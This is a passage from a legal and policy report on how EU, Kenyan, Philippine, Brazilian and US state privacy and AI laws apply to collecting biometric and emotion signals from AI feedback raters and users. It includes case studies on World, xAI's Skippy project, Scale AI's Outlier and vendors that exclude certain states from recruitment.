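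The order required World to stop scanning, remove its app from Philippine app stores and stop transferring data it had already collected. The company replied that it had spent a year working with regulators. It warned that the order could deny millions of Filipinos protection from scams and AI-driven fraud, and planned to ask the Commission to reconsider, according to Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025). No outcome of that request is known.

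### What the rulings mean for paid raters

None of the three authorities decided that people can never be paid when they give biometric data. In Kenya and the Philippines, the consent World obtained was defective for several other reasons, so it is hard to tell whether payment alone would have invalidated it. Brazil's decision is the clearest evidence on payment, because the ANPD banned the payments but still allowed World to scan people it did not pay.

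Unlike World's users, raters are paid for their judgement. For consent to be valid under the GDPR, a vendor should pay the same for typed and recorded explanations, and doing so also lets it show that it isn't paying for a voice or face. A bonus for switching on the webcam is much more like World's tokens, and a vendor should assume that regulators in all three countries would object to it.

A project in which every task requires a webcam is harder to judge. The vendor could argue that it pays an ordinary wage and that people know about the camera when they apply. But Justice Aburili was concerned that people might agree to data collection just to receive the reward, and a rater with no other work could be in the same position. Her order mentions only cryptocurrency, but her reasoning would be difficult to limit to it.

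One reasonable objection to this approach is that adults accept money for many unpleasant or risky things, including medical trials, and a ban on payment can deprive poor people of both the income and the choice. The objection is strongest when people understand what they are selling and can take it back. It is weaker for an iris or a voice, which someone could use to identify them for life, particularly if the buyer gives them a 29-page notice just beforehand. A vendor that wants to pay for recordings should therefore explain them well in advance, store as little as possible and be able to prove that it deletes them.

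The Commission's objection to excessive collection may threaten feedback projects more than its objection to payment does. Better consent forms wouldn't help a lab that measures raters' faces when it could ask which answer they prefer.

### Small fines, but other ways to enforce the law

The maximum fines in these countries vary enormously.

| Country | Status of face and voice measurements | Maximum administrative fine |
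|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Sensitive, even if they can't identify anyone | 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower |
| Philippines | Not on the statute's list of sensitive information, though the regulator treats biometric data as high-risk | 5 million pesos for a single act |
| India | No special category | 2.5 billion rupees for poor security, and less for most other breaches, once the duties apply |
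| Brazil | Sensitive if linked to a person | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per violation |
| China | Sensitive if they can identify someone | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |

Kenya's fines are unusually weak because they are capped at 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower. A large AI developer therefore faces the same maximum as a medium-sized local business with a turnover just above 500 million shillings (about $3.9 million). The GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher.

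Individual compensation in Kenya is also uncertain. The Act entitles people to compensation for damage, including distress, but in November 2026 a judge noted that it gives the regulator no express power to decide the amount. Rijo (2026), in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*, reports that the court set aside an award of 1.25 million shillings (about $9,700) over a camera in a clinic because the clinic had not had a hearing. The order about the camera remained in force, and the complaint returns to the regulator in January 2027. For raters who want compensation, going to court may be safer, but it costs more.

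Kenyan courts can still make orders that matter more to a developer than a fine. World had to delete its entire Kenyan dataset, and a lab that had already trained a model on such data could face a dispute about the model too. The High Court also confirmed that organisations can sue to protect other people's privacy, so raters needn't risk their jobs by suing in their own names. Foreign companies can't count on being outside the courts' jurisdiction. When Daniel Motaung, a former content moderator, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in Nairobi, Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024.

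### The GDPR applies to EU labs everywhere

Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers processing "in the context of the activities" of a company's establishment in the EU, regardless of where the processing takes place or the nationality and home of the people concerned. The EDPB's guidelines on territorial scope give the example of a French company that runs a car-sharing app only for customers in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. The company must follow the GDPR because it processes their data as part of its business in France. By the same reasoning, a lab in Paris has the same GDPR duties to raters in Nairobi as to raters in Lyon.

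A vendor in Nairobi that works for the Paris lab isn't necessarily subject to the GDPR itself. The lab must require the vendor by contract to protect the data, and needs further safeguards when it sends personal data from France to Kenya. A rater who doesn't get a satisfactory answer from the vendor can complain about the lab to the French data protection authority.

A lab with no EU establishment is subject to the GDPR only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Collecting data from raters in Nairobi meets neither condition, but offering a service to users in the EU meets the first. The GDPR therefore still applies when the lab learns from those users' chats or voices, wherever it hires its raters.

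Many American labs also have subsidiaries in the EU. If a Dublin team helps design the rating project or uses its results, Article 3(1) may apply to the raters' data as well. The connection is weaker if the subsidiary only sells subscriptions, since its sales team has nothing to do with the raters. But in *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a Spanish sales office was enough to bring an American search engine under EU data protection law, because the office's advertising sales made the search engine profitable. A rater's lawyer could argue that a European team's subscription sales do the same for a chatbot, but no court has settled the point for AI training.

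### Does the AI Act cover a model trained on emotion scores abroad?

Article 2(1) extends the AI Act to companies outside the EU in two main ways. It covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, and foreign providers and deployers "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a San Francisco lab runs an emotion classifier on its raters in Nairobi, trains a reward model on the scores, tunes a chatbot with it and sells the chatbot in France. The chatbot has to meet the Act's requirements for chatbots. It is much less clear whether the emotion ban applies to the classifier, which was used only in Kenya.

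The lab's opponents would first cite Recital 22, which states that the rule on outputs is meant to prevent companies from circumventing the Act. If a lab could score workers' emotions in Nairobi and sell the resulting chatbot in Paris, the ban would mainly change where the scoring happens. The opponents would also argue that offering the chatbot in the EU uses the scores there, because the scores helped determine which answers training rewarded and so affect every answer a French user gets.

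The lab has several good replies. The classifier's outputs are scores, and the lab finishes using them in California before the chatbot reaches France. Recital 22 describes a more direct arrangement, in which a European company sends work abroad and gets the results back. It also refers to protecting people located in the EU, and the raters are in Nairobi. The lab's best argument may be the Act's treatment of copyright. Recital 106 expects developers of general-purpose models to respect EU copyright rules wherever they train their models. Legislators therefore knew how to address training abroad, but they included no equivalent provision for emotion data.

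The lab's reading seems better. Otherwise the Act would apply to almost any software anywhere that had influenced a product later sold in Europe, and companies could not practically trace that influence. But the argument covers only the finished model. If the lab sends the scores to a team in Dublin, or lets that team use them to compare versions of the chatbot, someone is using the classifier's output in the EU. The ban could then apply to the lab in San Francisco and to any vendor that runs the classifier.

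A Paris lab can't use these arguments, because the Act covers deployers located in the EU whether or not their output is used there. It could argue instead that the ban protects only workers in the EU. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to protect against harmful effects of AI "in the Union", and the provision on affected persons covers only people located there. However, the emotion ban refers to "the workplace" without limiting where it is. Courts have not ruled on any of these questions, so the lab would be taking a serious risk.

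### Where the work happens decides the other two laws

The Platform Work Directive covers work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so a platform in Manila has to follow it for a rater in Lyon. If the work moves outside the EU, the Directive's ban on processing workers' emotional data no longer applies, even if the platform is French or the client is in Paris.

BIPA has no provision on conduct outside Illinois. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a state law without such a provision applies only if the relevant events occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Courts have applied this test to AI training data in lawsuits over Diversity in Faces, a dataset that IBM released in 2019 to help make face recognition fairer. IBM had taken about a million photos from Flickr and added measurements of the faces in them.

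Two Illinois residents whose photos were in the dataset, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and several companies that had obtained copies. In 2020, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the case against IBM on territorial grounds because it needed evidence about where the relevant conduct took place. In 2022, after reviewing the evidence in the cases against Microsoft and Amazon, a judge in Seattle ruled that neither company had done enough in Illinois for BIPA to apply. The plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had uploaded their photos there, but the people who downloaded the dataset for Microsoft were in Washington State and New York.

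These rulings help a developer that obtains existing data elsewhere but are less useful to one that records people in Illinois. In *Patel v. Facebook*, the Ninth Circuit thought it reasonable to infer that Illinois legislators wanted to protect people in the state even if some of the processing happened outside it. A San Francisco lab that records a rater in Chicago can't avoid BIPA by storing the voiceprint in Oregon, but it can usually avoid the law by hiring a rater in Nairobi instead.

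### One project in Nairobi, run from three cities

Suppose 400 raters in Nairobi compare chatbot answers in front of a webcam and explain their choices aloud. Software scores their satisfaction from their faces and makes voiceprints to confirm who is speaking. The laws that apply depend on who runs the project.

| Law | Lab in Paris | Lab in San Francisco | Vendor in Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's Data Protection Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
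| GDPR | Yes | Usually not | Not usually, but EU clients must impose duties by contract |
| AI Act's emotion ban | Probably | Only if someone uses the scores in the EU, on the better reading | Yes, if it supplies scores for use in the EU |
| Platform Work Directive | No | No | No |
| BIPA | No | No | Possibly |

The Paris lab gains little by hiring in Nairobi. It should drop the satisfaction scores, because the AI Act probably still bans them. The voiceprints are special category data under the GDPR and sensitive data in Kenya, so the lab needs consent that satisfies both laws. It also has to submit an impact assessment in Kenya 60 days before it starts processing the data. Its simplest option is to let raters type their explanations and to verify their identities without their voices.

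The move makes a real difference for the San Francisco lab. Kenya has no ban on emotion recognition at work. California's AB 1883 is unlikely to help the raters, because California courts presume that state laws don't apply to work done elsewhere, and the state's main privacy law protects only California residents. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act if the lab deceived the raters, because it can protect foreign victims when important conduct takes place in the United States. Otherwise the lab mainly has to satisfy Kenyan law, which requires consent to process the facial measurements and voiceprints in California. The lab can't assume that paying the raters makes their consent valid. It must also keep the scores away from any European office.

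The Chicago vendor's position is the most uncertain. BIPA's protection isn't limited to Illinois residents. In *Monroy v. Shutterfly* (2017), a federal court allowed a Florida resident to sue over a face template made from a photo of him that a friend had uploaded from Chicago. A rater in Nairobi has a weaker connection to Illinois because the recording happens in Kenya. The case against the vendor is stronger if its servers in Illinois extract the voiceprints and its staff there decide how to use them and sell them to labs. If all 400 raters won negligence claims over the collection alone, the damages would be roughly ten times the maximum Kenyan fine.

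The vendor could greatly reduce its risk under BIPA, including its risk under the ban on selling voiceprints, if it checked raters' voices on their own computers, deleted the voiceprints there, and sent only transcripts and ratings to Chicago. Moving the servers to another state would also weaken the connection to Illinois, but the raters would still have their rights under Kenyan law.

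## A verdict for each kind of feedback, and designs that avoid the problem

Ratings and typed comments pass every check in the EU, Illinois and Texas. Scoring a rater's voice or face for emotion is illegal in the EU whatever precautions the developer takes, but legal in Illinois with a signed release and in Texas with simple consent. Most other combinations of feedback and jurisdiction are lawful under certain conditions. The main exceptions are mouse tracks and gaze data from EU raters, whose legality is unclear because nobody yet knows whether a predicted preference counts as an emotion.

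The table's verdicts apply to a developer who wants the data to train a reward model. "Lawful with conditions" means the developer can make the collection lawful by taking the step given in the cell. "Unsettled" means no such step exists and lawyers can reasonably disagree. The Illinois and Texas columns cover those states' biometric laws and apply to both raters and users.

| Signal | EU rater | EU user | Person in Illinois | Person in Texas |
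|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and typed text | Lawful: rating is the job | Lawful with conditions: notice and an opt-out | Lawful: BIPA excludes writing samples | Lawful: not on the state's list |
| Mouse and keystrokes | Unsettled: a preference may be an emotion | Lawful with conditions: consent under the cookie rule | Lawful: not on BIPA's list | Lawful: not on the state's list |
| Voice kept as content | Lawful with conditions: typing must be a real alternative | Lawful with conditions: notice and a way to refuse training | Lawful with conditions: signed release, in case it is a voiceprint | Lawful with conditions: consent, which can be spoken |
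| Voice scored for tone | Banned: infers emotion at work | Lawful with conditions: separate consent and a clear notice | Lawful with conditions: signed release for the audio | Lawful with conditions: consent for the audio |
| Face video kept | Lawful with conditions: refusing must cost nothing | Lawful with conditions: separate consent | Lawful with conditions: signed release, in case software scans the face | Lawful with conditions: consent, for the same reason |
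| Face video scored | Banned: infers emotion at work | Lawful with conditions: separate consent and a clear notice | Lawful with conditions: signed release for the face scan | Lawful with conditions: consent to the face scan |
| Gaze | Unsettled: a preference may be an emotion | Lawful with conditions: consent | Lawful with conditions: signed release if the tracker maps the face | Lawful with conditions: consent if the tracker maps the face |
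| Brain and heart signals | Banned for feelings and attention, unsettled for noticing a mistake | Lawful with conditions: explicit consent, since the signals can reveal illness | Lawful: not on BIPA's list | Lawful: not on the state's list |

The table doesn't cover two further points. From December 2027, emotion scoring of EU users must also meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and users in Texas may have further rights under the state's general privacy act.

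### The surprising and disputed cells

European and Illinois law give a developer reasons to delete different data. A Dublin lab with valid consent can keep video of its raters as long as no software scores their emotions. In Chicago, a score such as "irritation 0.7" is harmless because it can't identify anyone, but the recording behind it might. Deleting the recording and keeping the score lowers the risk in Chicago but still breaks the law in Dublin. A company that runs one project in both cities would do better to keep only the raters' clicks and transcripts of their comments.

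Brain signals recorded by EEG are arguably the most intimate data in the table, yet the biometric laws of Illinois and Texas don't mention them. A ten-second spoken comment, by contrast, may require a signature in Illinois. For an EU rater, the verdict depends on what the software infers. The European Commission treats attention as an emotion, but the brain's response to a mistake could be simple recognition that something is wrong, which may not count as one.

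European regulators may soon have to decide how far a platform can log raters' keystrokes and mouse movements. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the American company behind Outlier, a platform where freelancers write prompts and rank chatbot answers. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the number of freelancers at more than 900,000. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, reports an allegation that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that supported the complaints, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video replay of an entire work session.

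Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports Scale AI's reply that the claims are unfounded, that Outlier discloses its practices and that these require contributors' consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Because they rest on data protection law, rulings could show whether consent is a defence for tracking raters, but won't settle whether a preference is an emotion. If people can't work on Outlier without agreeing, their consent is probably invalid under the EDPB's guidelines. Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single authority leads the case. Regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria will each handle their own complaints and may reach different answers.

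In the US columns, "lawful" for mouse movements and keystrokes means only that the biometric laws don't apply. Recording them can still cause other problems, as Meta found with its own staff. Roytburg (2026) reports that in April Meta was installing software on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training. Meta wanted to teach models how people use menus and keyboard shortcuts, not to collect preference data, but a feedback project could record the same things.

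According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme because they worried it could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Meta suspended it after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme came back.

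The text a keystroke logger captures can be much more sensitive than the typist's hand movements, and it can belong to someone else. Engadget's *Meta's employee mouse tracking program could reportedly violate EU privacy laws* cites Reuters reporting that Meta's tool could capture emails and chats from employees outside the US. A feedback tool can avoid most of these problems if it works only inside the window that displays the answers and records when keys are pressed but not which ones.

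The legal status of stored face images is disputed in Illinois because software usually processes them. In October 2026, Illinois resident Cesar Padilla sued over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company. According to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026), Padilla uploaded selfies and asked for images such as a professional headshot, and he alleges that Grok captured biometrics from the selfies without written consent. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes the case as a proposed class action in Illinois federal court. The allegations are unproven. But if a model has to scan a face's geometry to edit it, a reward model that takes in video of a rater's face might scan it too, even if it outputs only a number.

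### Project Skippy in Dublin, Chicago and Austin

In 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, asked more than 200 employees to let it record their faces for a project called Skippy. Business Insider obtained internal documents and messages about the project, and The Wall Street Journal later reviewed a recording of a staff meeting. The two accounts are consistent on most points but give different impressions of how free employees were to refuse.

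Tangermann, in *Leaked Documents Show xAI Employees Were Alarmed*, summarises the Business Insider report. Employees recorded conversations of 15 to 30 minutes with colleagues, answering questions such as how to "secretly manipulate people to get your way" and whether they would date someone with children. One worker asked whether xAI could make their face say something they had never said. The consent form limited the data to training and ruled out creating "a digital version of you". Some employees opted out.

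The Journal's account is harsher. According to *xAI used employee biometric data to train Elon Musk’s AI girlfriend*, a company lawyer told staff in April that they would need to provide biometric data. AI tutors, the employees who train Grok, were to sign a form granting xAI "a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free license" to their faces and voices. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* adds that several employees asked whether they could change their minds later, and the project leader referred them to the contacts on a slide. A week after the meeting, xAI told tutors it expected them to "actively participate in gathering or providing data". Both accounts can be true, since some people may have declined before that message or despite it.

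The Journal also reported that xAI used the data to train Ani, a sexualised anime companion released in July. Tangermann had considered the connection between the data and Ani unclear. The Daily Beast's *Musk Ordered Staff to Hand Over Biometric Data* reported that Ani's sexual replies put off some of the employees. xAI answered the Daily Beast's request for comment with the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

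xAI ran Skippy to teach a model how people express themselves, not to gather preferences. The lawyer said xAI wanted its avatars to act and look human in conversation, and nothing in the reports suggests that it used the footage to learn which answers employees liked. The case is still useful because xAI drew on the same people who judge Grok's answers, and a feedback project could use the same cameras and a similar form.

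In Dublin, the emotion ban wouldn't stop xAI from filming employees, because a model that learns when to smile doesn't infer what any employee feels. xAI would break the ban if it sorted the footage with software that labels clips "amused" or "annoyed", since that software would infer the emotions of people at work.

The GDPR is the bigger obstacle in Dublin. If recording was a job requirement, the employees' consent wasn't freely given, and a perpetual licence can't take away their right to withdraw it. Even if xAI had another legal ground for recording faces, it would probably need explicit consent for the conversations, because an answer about dating can reveal someone's sexual orientation, which is special category data. It could fix the project by making participation optional, dropping questions about private life and deleting people's footage when they withdraw.

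Pressure on employees matters less in Chicago, because BIPA lets an employer make a release a condition of employment. But a licence to use someone's likeness doesn't automatically include the notice that a BIPA release needs, and a perpetual licence conflicts with the Act's deadline for destroying biometric data. The right to sub-license is riskier still. If xAI extracted voiceprints or face scans and charged another company for access to them, it would break the Act's ban on profiting from biometric data, even if the release met every requirement.

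This assumes that training an avatar creates a biometric identifier, and a similar question is at issue in the narrators' pending lawsuits. If training does create one and the form is defective, 200 employees with one face scan and one voiceprint each could recover a total of $400,000 for negligent violations or $2 million for reckless ones.

xAI may not have had any tutors in Illinois to record. In xAI's *AI Tutor*, a job advert from February 2025, the company stated that it was unable to hire in Wyoming or Illinois. xAI's *Model Behavior Tutor*, a later advert for remote work "from any location worldwide", contains the same exclusion. Neither advert gives a reason. The exclusion is older than the April meeting and Wyoming has no law like BIPA, so it would be a guess to blame biometric law.

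Austin would be the easiest place to run Skippy. Spoken consent would be enough, and Texas's biometric law doesn't forbid making consent a job requirement. The exemption for AI training covers much of what xAI would do with the data after collecting it. If xAI later used the identifiers for another commercial purpose, it would lose that exemption, and the state's limits on disclosure and storage would apply. xAI might be tempted to do so because the licence is broad.

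Suppose xAI had scored the same footage to find out which of Grok's replies pleased its tutors. The legal analysis would hardly change in Chicago or Austin. In Dublin, better consent could have made the original project legal, but the AI Act would prohibit this one even with the tutors' consent.

### What each design solves and what it costs

A developer can often collect the useful part of a signal without the part that causes legal trouble, but none of the designs below removes every problem.

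| Design | Legal problem it solves | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people instead of inferring | The AI Act's emotion ban and the state biometric laws | GDPR ground and notice |
| Process on the device and send only coordinates or a score | Much of the risk of holding a face scan or voiceprint | The emotion ban, if the software infers an emotion |
| Have people label the recordings | The emotion ban, which covers only AI systems | Every rule on the recordings themselves |
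| Hire actors to portray reactions | The emotion ban, because the script supplies the label | A release in Illinois and consent in Texas |
| Strip or transform voices | Voiceprint claims, if nobody can identify the speaker | The emotion ban, if software scores the remaining tone |
| Separate identity checks from feedback | Much of the argument that a feedback recording can identify its speaker | The rules on the identity check |
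| Delete templates on schedule | Retention limits in the EU, Illinois and Texas | Liability for missing consent or a banned inference |

#### Asking people

Asking raters adds little work, since they are already there to give judgements. Getting feedback from users is harder because most ignore the buttons, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that frequent requests can make people less satisfied with a product. A developer can instead ask rarely and at random. If a chatbot had a million conversations a day and asked for a rating in one of every 200, it would make 5,000 requests daily, and most users would seldom see one. Random requests would also reach some people who never click a button on their own, although they could still ignore the question.

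#### Processing on the device

The webcam study by Chang and colleagues already stored gaze coordinates instead of video, so its results show what a coordinates-only design can achieve. It didn't compare the coordinates with full video, so it can't show how much they leave out. The researchers flagged 39 of 83 workers because too little of their gaze fell inside the reply boxes or they had viewed too little of the text, and without video, the researchers couldn't try better tracking software on those sessions.

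Mouse data, which mattered more than gaze in that study, can be reduced much further. The classifier used summary features such as reading times, not the raw tracks. A script in the browser could calculate the mouse features and send only those, instead of a position every tenth of a second, and a classifier of this kind would work just as well. But the researchers found the best features by examining complete tracks, so a developer would first need a pilot with volunteers who agree to full recording.

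Processing data on the rater's device does not remove every legal problem. Software that scores a rater's satisfaction still infers an emotion at work, even if it runs on the rater's own laptop. The GDPR can also apply to data that never leave the laptop. The Court of Justice held in 2018 that an organisation can be jointly responsible for processing even if it has no access to the data (C-25/17, a case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door).

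#### Human labels and actors

Human labels are lawful where software labels are not, but they are expensive. If 400 raters each complete 30 sessions with ten minutes of video per session, someone has to watch 2,000 hours of footage. The labels may also be inaccurate, because people misread faces too.

Actors suit a project like Skippy much better than they suit preference collection. They can be hired specifically to be recorded performing an emotion such as amusement, which avoids most doubts about whether they could refuse. The script specifies the emotion, so no software has to infer it. But an actor who pretends to dislike an answer reveals nothing about whether the answer was bad. Acted expressions also tend to be clearer and stronger than real ones, so a model trained on them may do badly with a tired rater's faint frown.

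#### Changing the voice

Voice anonymisation makes the speaker sound like someone else and tries to preserve everything else. In the 2024 round of the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition, the organisers tested six baseline systems. Speech recognition software got about 2% of words wrong in the original recordings and 3–10% after anonymisation. Emotion recognition got much worse, with average accuracy across four emotions falling from 71% to between 36% and 53%, when guessing would give 25%. Actors performed the emotional speech, so the loss on ordinary comments could be different.

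These figures make voice anonymisation unattractive for reward models. It removes much of the tone, and a developer who wants only the words can use a transcript. The emotion ban still applies to any tone that remains, even if nobody could identify the speaker. In Illinois, the developer should transform the voice on the rater's device, because a company that first stores the original recording still has the voiceprint problem.

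#### Separating identity from feedback

Vendors have good reasons to check who is working, but the feedback system doesn't need workers' identities. Chang and colleagues tried giving their classifier an input that showed which of the five most active workers had produced each track. The input either had no effect or made the classifier less accurate, so they left it out. Leaving out identity did no harm in that study, but it would be a greater loss for a developer who wants to tune a chatbot to individual tastes.

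The vendor could have a separate service verify a rater's identity and return only "yes" or "no". The vendor would store the recordings under a code that the service never sees. After *Delgado*, this separation would help a vendor in Illinois argue that its recordings are not voiceprints. It also protects the Texas exemption for AI training.

The identity check still has to be lawful. The complaints against Scale AI also concern Persona, a verification company to which Outlier's workers must submit identity documents and video of their faces. According to Bot Mutiny, noyb alleges that these checks were invasive and that workers had to repeat them without explanation. A vendor should be able to explain why one check at registration isn't enough, and offer a method without a face scan.

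#### Deleting on schedule

Deletion works best when the developer sets the date before recording anyone. A lab that deletes voiceprints and face templates as soon as it has trained the reward model should meet the deadlines in Illinois and Texas, provided the training doesn't take too long. The lab also has to delete backups and any copies held by vendors.

The lab gives up the chance to reanalyse the data with better software. This matters less for preference data, because a lab needs new judgements in every round anyway. It can also keep the ratings after deleting the templates, as long as it has a lawful ground for doing so.

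## Whether the laws shift collection toward less protected people

Biometric laws move some data collection from one US state to another. Universities and data vendors openly turn away residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington, and some give state privacy law as the reason. The evidence that these laws push work to poorer countries is much weaker. Companies were already sending such work abroad for the low wages, and much of it involves text, which biometric laws don't restrict.

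A person can be less protected because the local law is weaker, the authorities rarely enforce it, or the person needs the money too much to refuse. These don't always go together. Kenya's data protection act is stricter than the GDPR in some respects, but its fines are tiny. Georgia has no biometric law, yet someone in Atlanta can earn several hundred dollars for one recording session.

| Shift | How the people affected may be less protected | Evidence that the law causes it |
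|---|---|---|
| To other US states | Weaker law | Strong, because some recruiters give the reason |
| To other countries | Weaker enforcement and bargaining power, sometimes weaker law | Weak, because low wages explain most of it |
| From raters to users | Weaker law in the EU, but stronger law in Washington State | An incentive, but no known case |
| To signals the law doesn't cover | Weaker law for the same people | An incentive, but no known case |

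### A speech project that can't recruit in its home state

The clearest case is the Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It records people whom voice assistants often misunderstand. The project states on its website that it can't recruit in Illinois, Texas or Washington "because of their state privacy laws". It has turned away residents of these states since it began enrolling people in March 2023.

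The Speech Accessibility Project began with people who have Parkinson's disease and later added people with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or ALS, and people who had had a stroke. About 2,000 people had submitted recordings by the end of September 2025. In May 2026, the project opened a new phase for adults who stutter or are deaf or hard of hearing, and excluded the same three states.

The Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions* says that participants read sentences aloud or answer questions such as how they would spend a rainy day. They receive $180 in gift cards, and a caregiver who helps them can receive up to $90. The project collects speech rather than preferences between chatbot answers, but a developer who wants people to explain such preferences aloud has to make similar recordings and faces the same state laws.

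People in the excluded states lose the payment and the chance to contribute, but they still benefit from the results. Microsoft has announced accuracy gains of 18% to 60% from the data. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used over 400 hours of recordings from more than 500 people. The best system made about eight errors per 100 words. A Texan with Parkinson's can benefit from that progress as much as an Ohioan can, unless the Texan has a regional accent that few participants share. The three states have about 52 million residents, or 15% of the US population, so this could affect many people.

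*Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that participants in the Speech Accessibility Project record at home on their own computers or phones. Distance therefore isn't the obstacle, but things other than the law also keep people out. Partner organisations put 4,500 potential participants in touch with the project during its first three years of recruitment, but fewer than half enrolled. The project reported in August 2025 that potential participants didn't know about it or didn't trust it, and that some had had bad experiences with research.

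The exclusion is puzzling because a signed release would normally make the recording lawful in Illinois, and participants already sign consent documents before they record, according to the Speech Accessibility Project's sign-up page. The project doesn't explain its decision further, but a likely obstacle is BIPA's three-year deletion deadline, which consent can't extend.

Speech researchers want to keep their data for much longer. Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, who leads the Speech Accessibility Project, previously built a smaller database of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slurred or hard to understand. It became a standard benchmark, and the work improved recognition rates for people with cerebral palsy fourfold, according to the project's *Voice recognition project recruiting adults with cerebral palsy* (2024). Recalling such a dataset from every lab that has copied it would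 be very difficult.

The university is probably exempt from BIPA as a state agency, but the five companies that receive its recordings aren't. All five are now defendants in the narrators' lawsuits over AI and voices. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that Meta extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. These suits came three years after the exclusion began, so they can't have caused it, but they give the sponsors a reason to keep it.

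### Vendors turn away the same states

Commercial data vendors have similar rules. DataForce's *Remote Data Contributor*, an advert for a project called Orchid, offers $30 for 20 minutes of recorded prompts. DataForce wants African American voices to reduce bias in voice assistants, but it doesn't accept people in Illinois, Washington or Texas. Texas has the largest Black population of any state, so the exclusion works against the project's purpose. The outsourcing company TaskUs applied the same rule in TaskVerse's *Earn $35 by reading short scripts!*, an advert for people to record 100 sentences to train AI.

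Neither advert gives a reason for the exclusion, but the choice of states suggests that biometric privacy law is the reason. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026) identifies Texas, Illinois and Washington as states with standalone biometric privacy laws.

DataForce's rules for a photo project match legal boundaries even more closely, and the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In *Photography Content Specialist*, the vendor accepts pictures taken in public places or showing identifiable people only if they come from 28 listed states. The other 22 are Illinois, Washington, Nevada and all 19 states that had passed a broad consumer privacy law by the end of 2025 (not counting Florida, whose law covers few companies).

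Other lists of excluded states are harder to explain. In April 2026, recruiters offered $25 an hour for "walk-and-talk" videos of local places to train AI. DiversityJobs' *Mobile UI Video Creator* (2026) cites "consent regulations" for excluding residents of Texas, Illinois, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Vermont. Aquent's *City Guide Video Creator*, which has almost the same job description, excludes California instead of Vermont, and neither listing excludes Washington. Massachusetts has no biometric law like Illinois's, so employment law or rules on recording conversations may also have influenced these lists.

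Two in-person studies ask on their sign-up forms where people live, without explaining how they use the answer. The *$150 Los Angeles Technology Study*, which films people and collects their selfies, asks about Illinois, Washington and Texas. The *$595 NYC Metro In-Home Technology Study*, which records people's home life for up to ten hours, adds Colorado and "any European or African country". If the New York study rejects everyone who answers yes, it excludes residents of Africa as well as Europe, which doesn't fit the idea that companies are simply moving collection to places with weak protection.

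### Lawsuits matter more than the wording of the law

Large companies seem to respond to enforcement. In 2022, Meta withdrew some Instagram and Facebook filters in Illinois and Texas but not in Washington. Mondaq's *A Social Media Influencer's Nightmare* suggests this was because Washington's attorney general had never actively enforced the state's biometric law, while the Texas attorney general was pursuing companies. Illinois plaintiffs filed 163 class actions under BIPA between 2008 and 2018, and well over 300 in 2019 alone.

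Companies have also kept other products out of Illinois. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognises familiar faces, according to Trusted Reviews. Amazon is withholding a face recognition feature for its Ring doorbells from Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon, according to EFF, a digital rights group. When asked whether it would offer the feature in Washington, in other states that require consent or in Europe, Amazon replied only that customers should follow the law (EFF, 2025). These cases are weaker evidence about raters because a vendor can get a signed release from everyone it pays, which isn't possible with everyone who walks past a doorbell.

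Data vendors exclude Washington even though the risk of a lawsuit there is lower, because they lose little by being cautious. Excluding three states removes about 15% of a vendor's potential recruits, while a person who earns $30 from the Orchid project could claim at least $1,000 under BIPA if the vendor negligently made a voiceprint without a release. A vendor may also apply a standard list of excluded states without much thought. In February 2026, DataForce excluded the same three states from a project that collected pictures of loyalty cards and event tickets, which contain no voices and usually no faces (DataForce, 2026).

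Recruiters don't seem to reopen a state quickly when its law becomes milder. Illinois cut the potential damages under its biometric law in August 2024, and Texas exempted much AI training from its own in January 2026. The loyalty card project and the Speech Accessibility Project's latest phase still excluded both states after these changes.

Not every project has such rules. DataForce's *Bonus For English Speakers (All accents welcome!)* barred only residents of Hawaii from recording voice commands for cars. Centific's *User Experience Researcher* offered people in Seattle money to record video clips for AI training. The adverts show that exclusions exist, but measuring how common they are would require a full sample of vendors' projects.

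### Weaker law doesn't always mean lower pay

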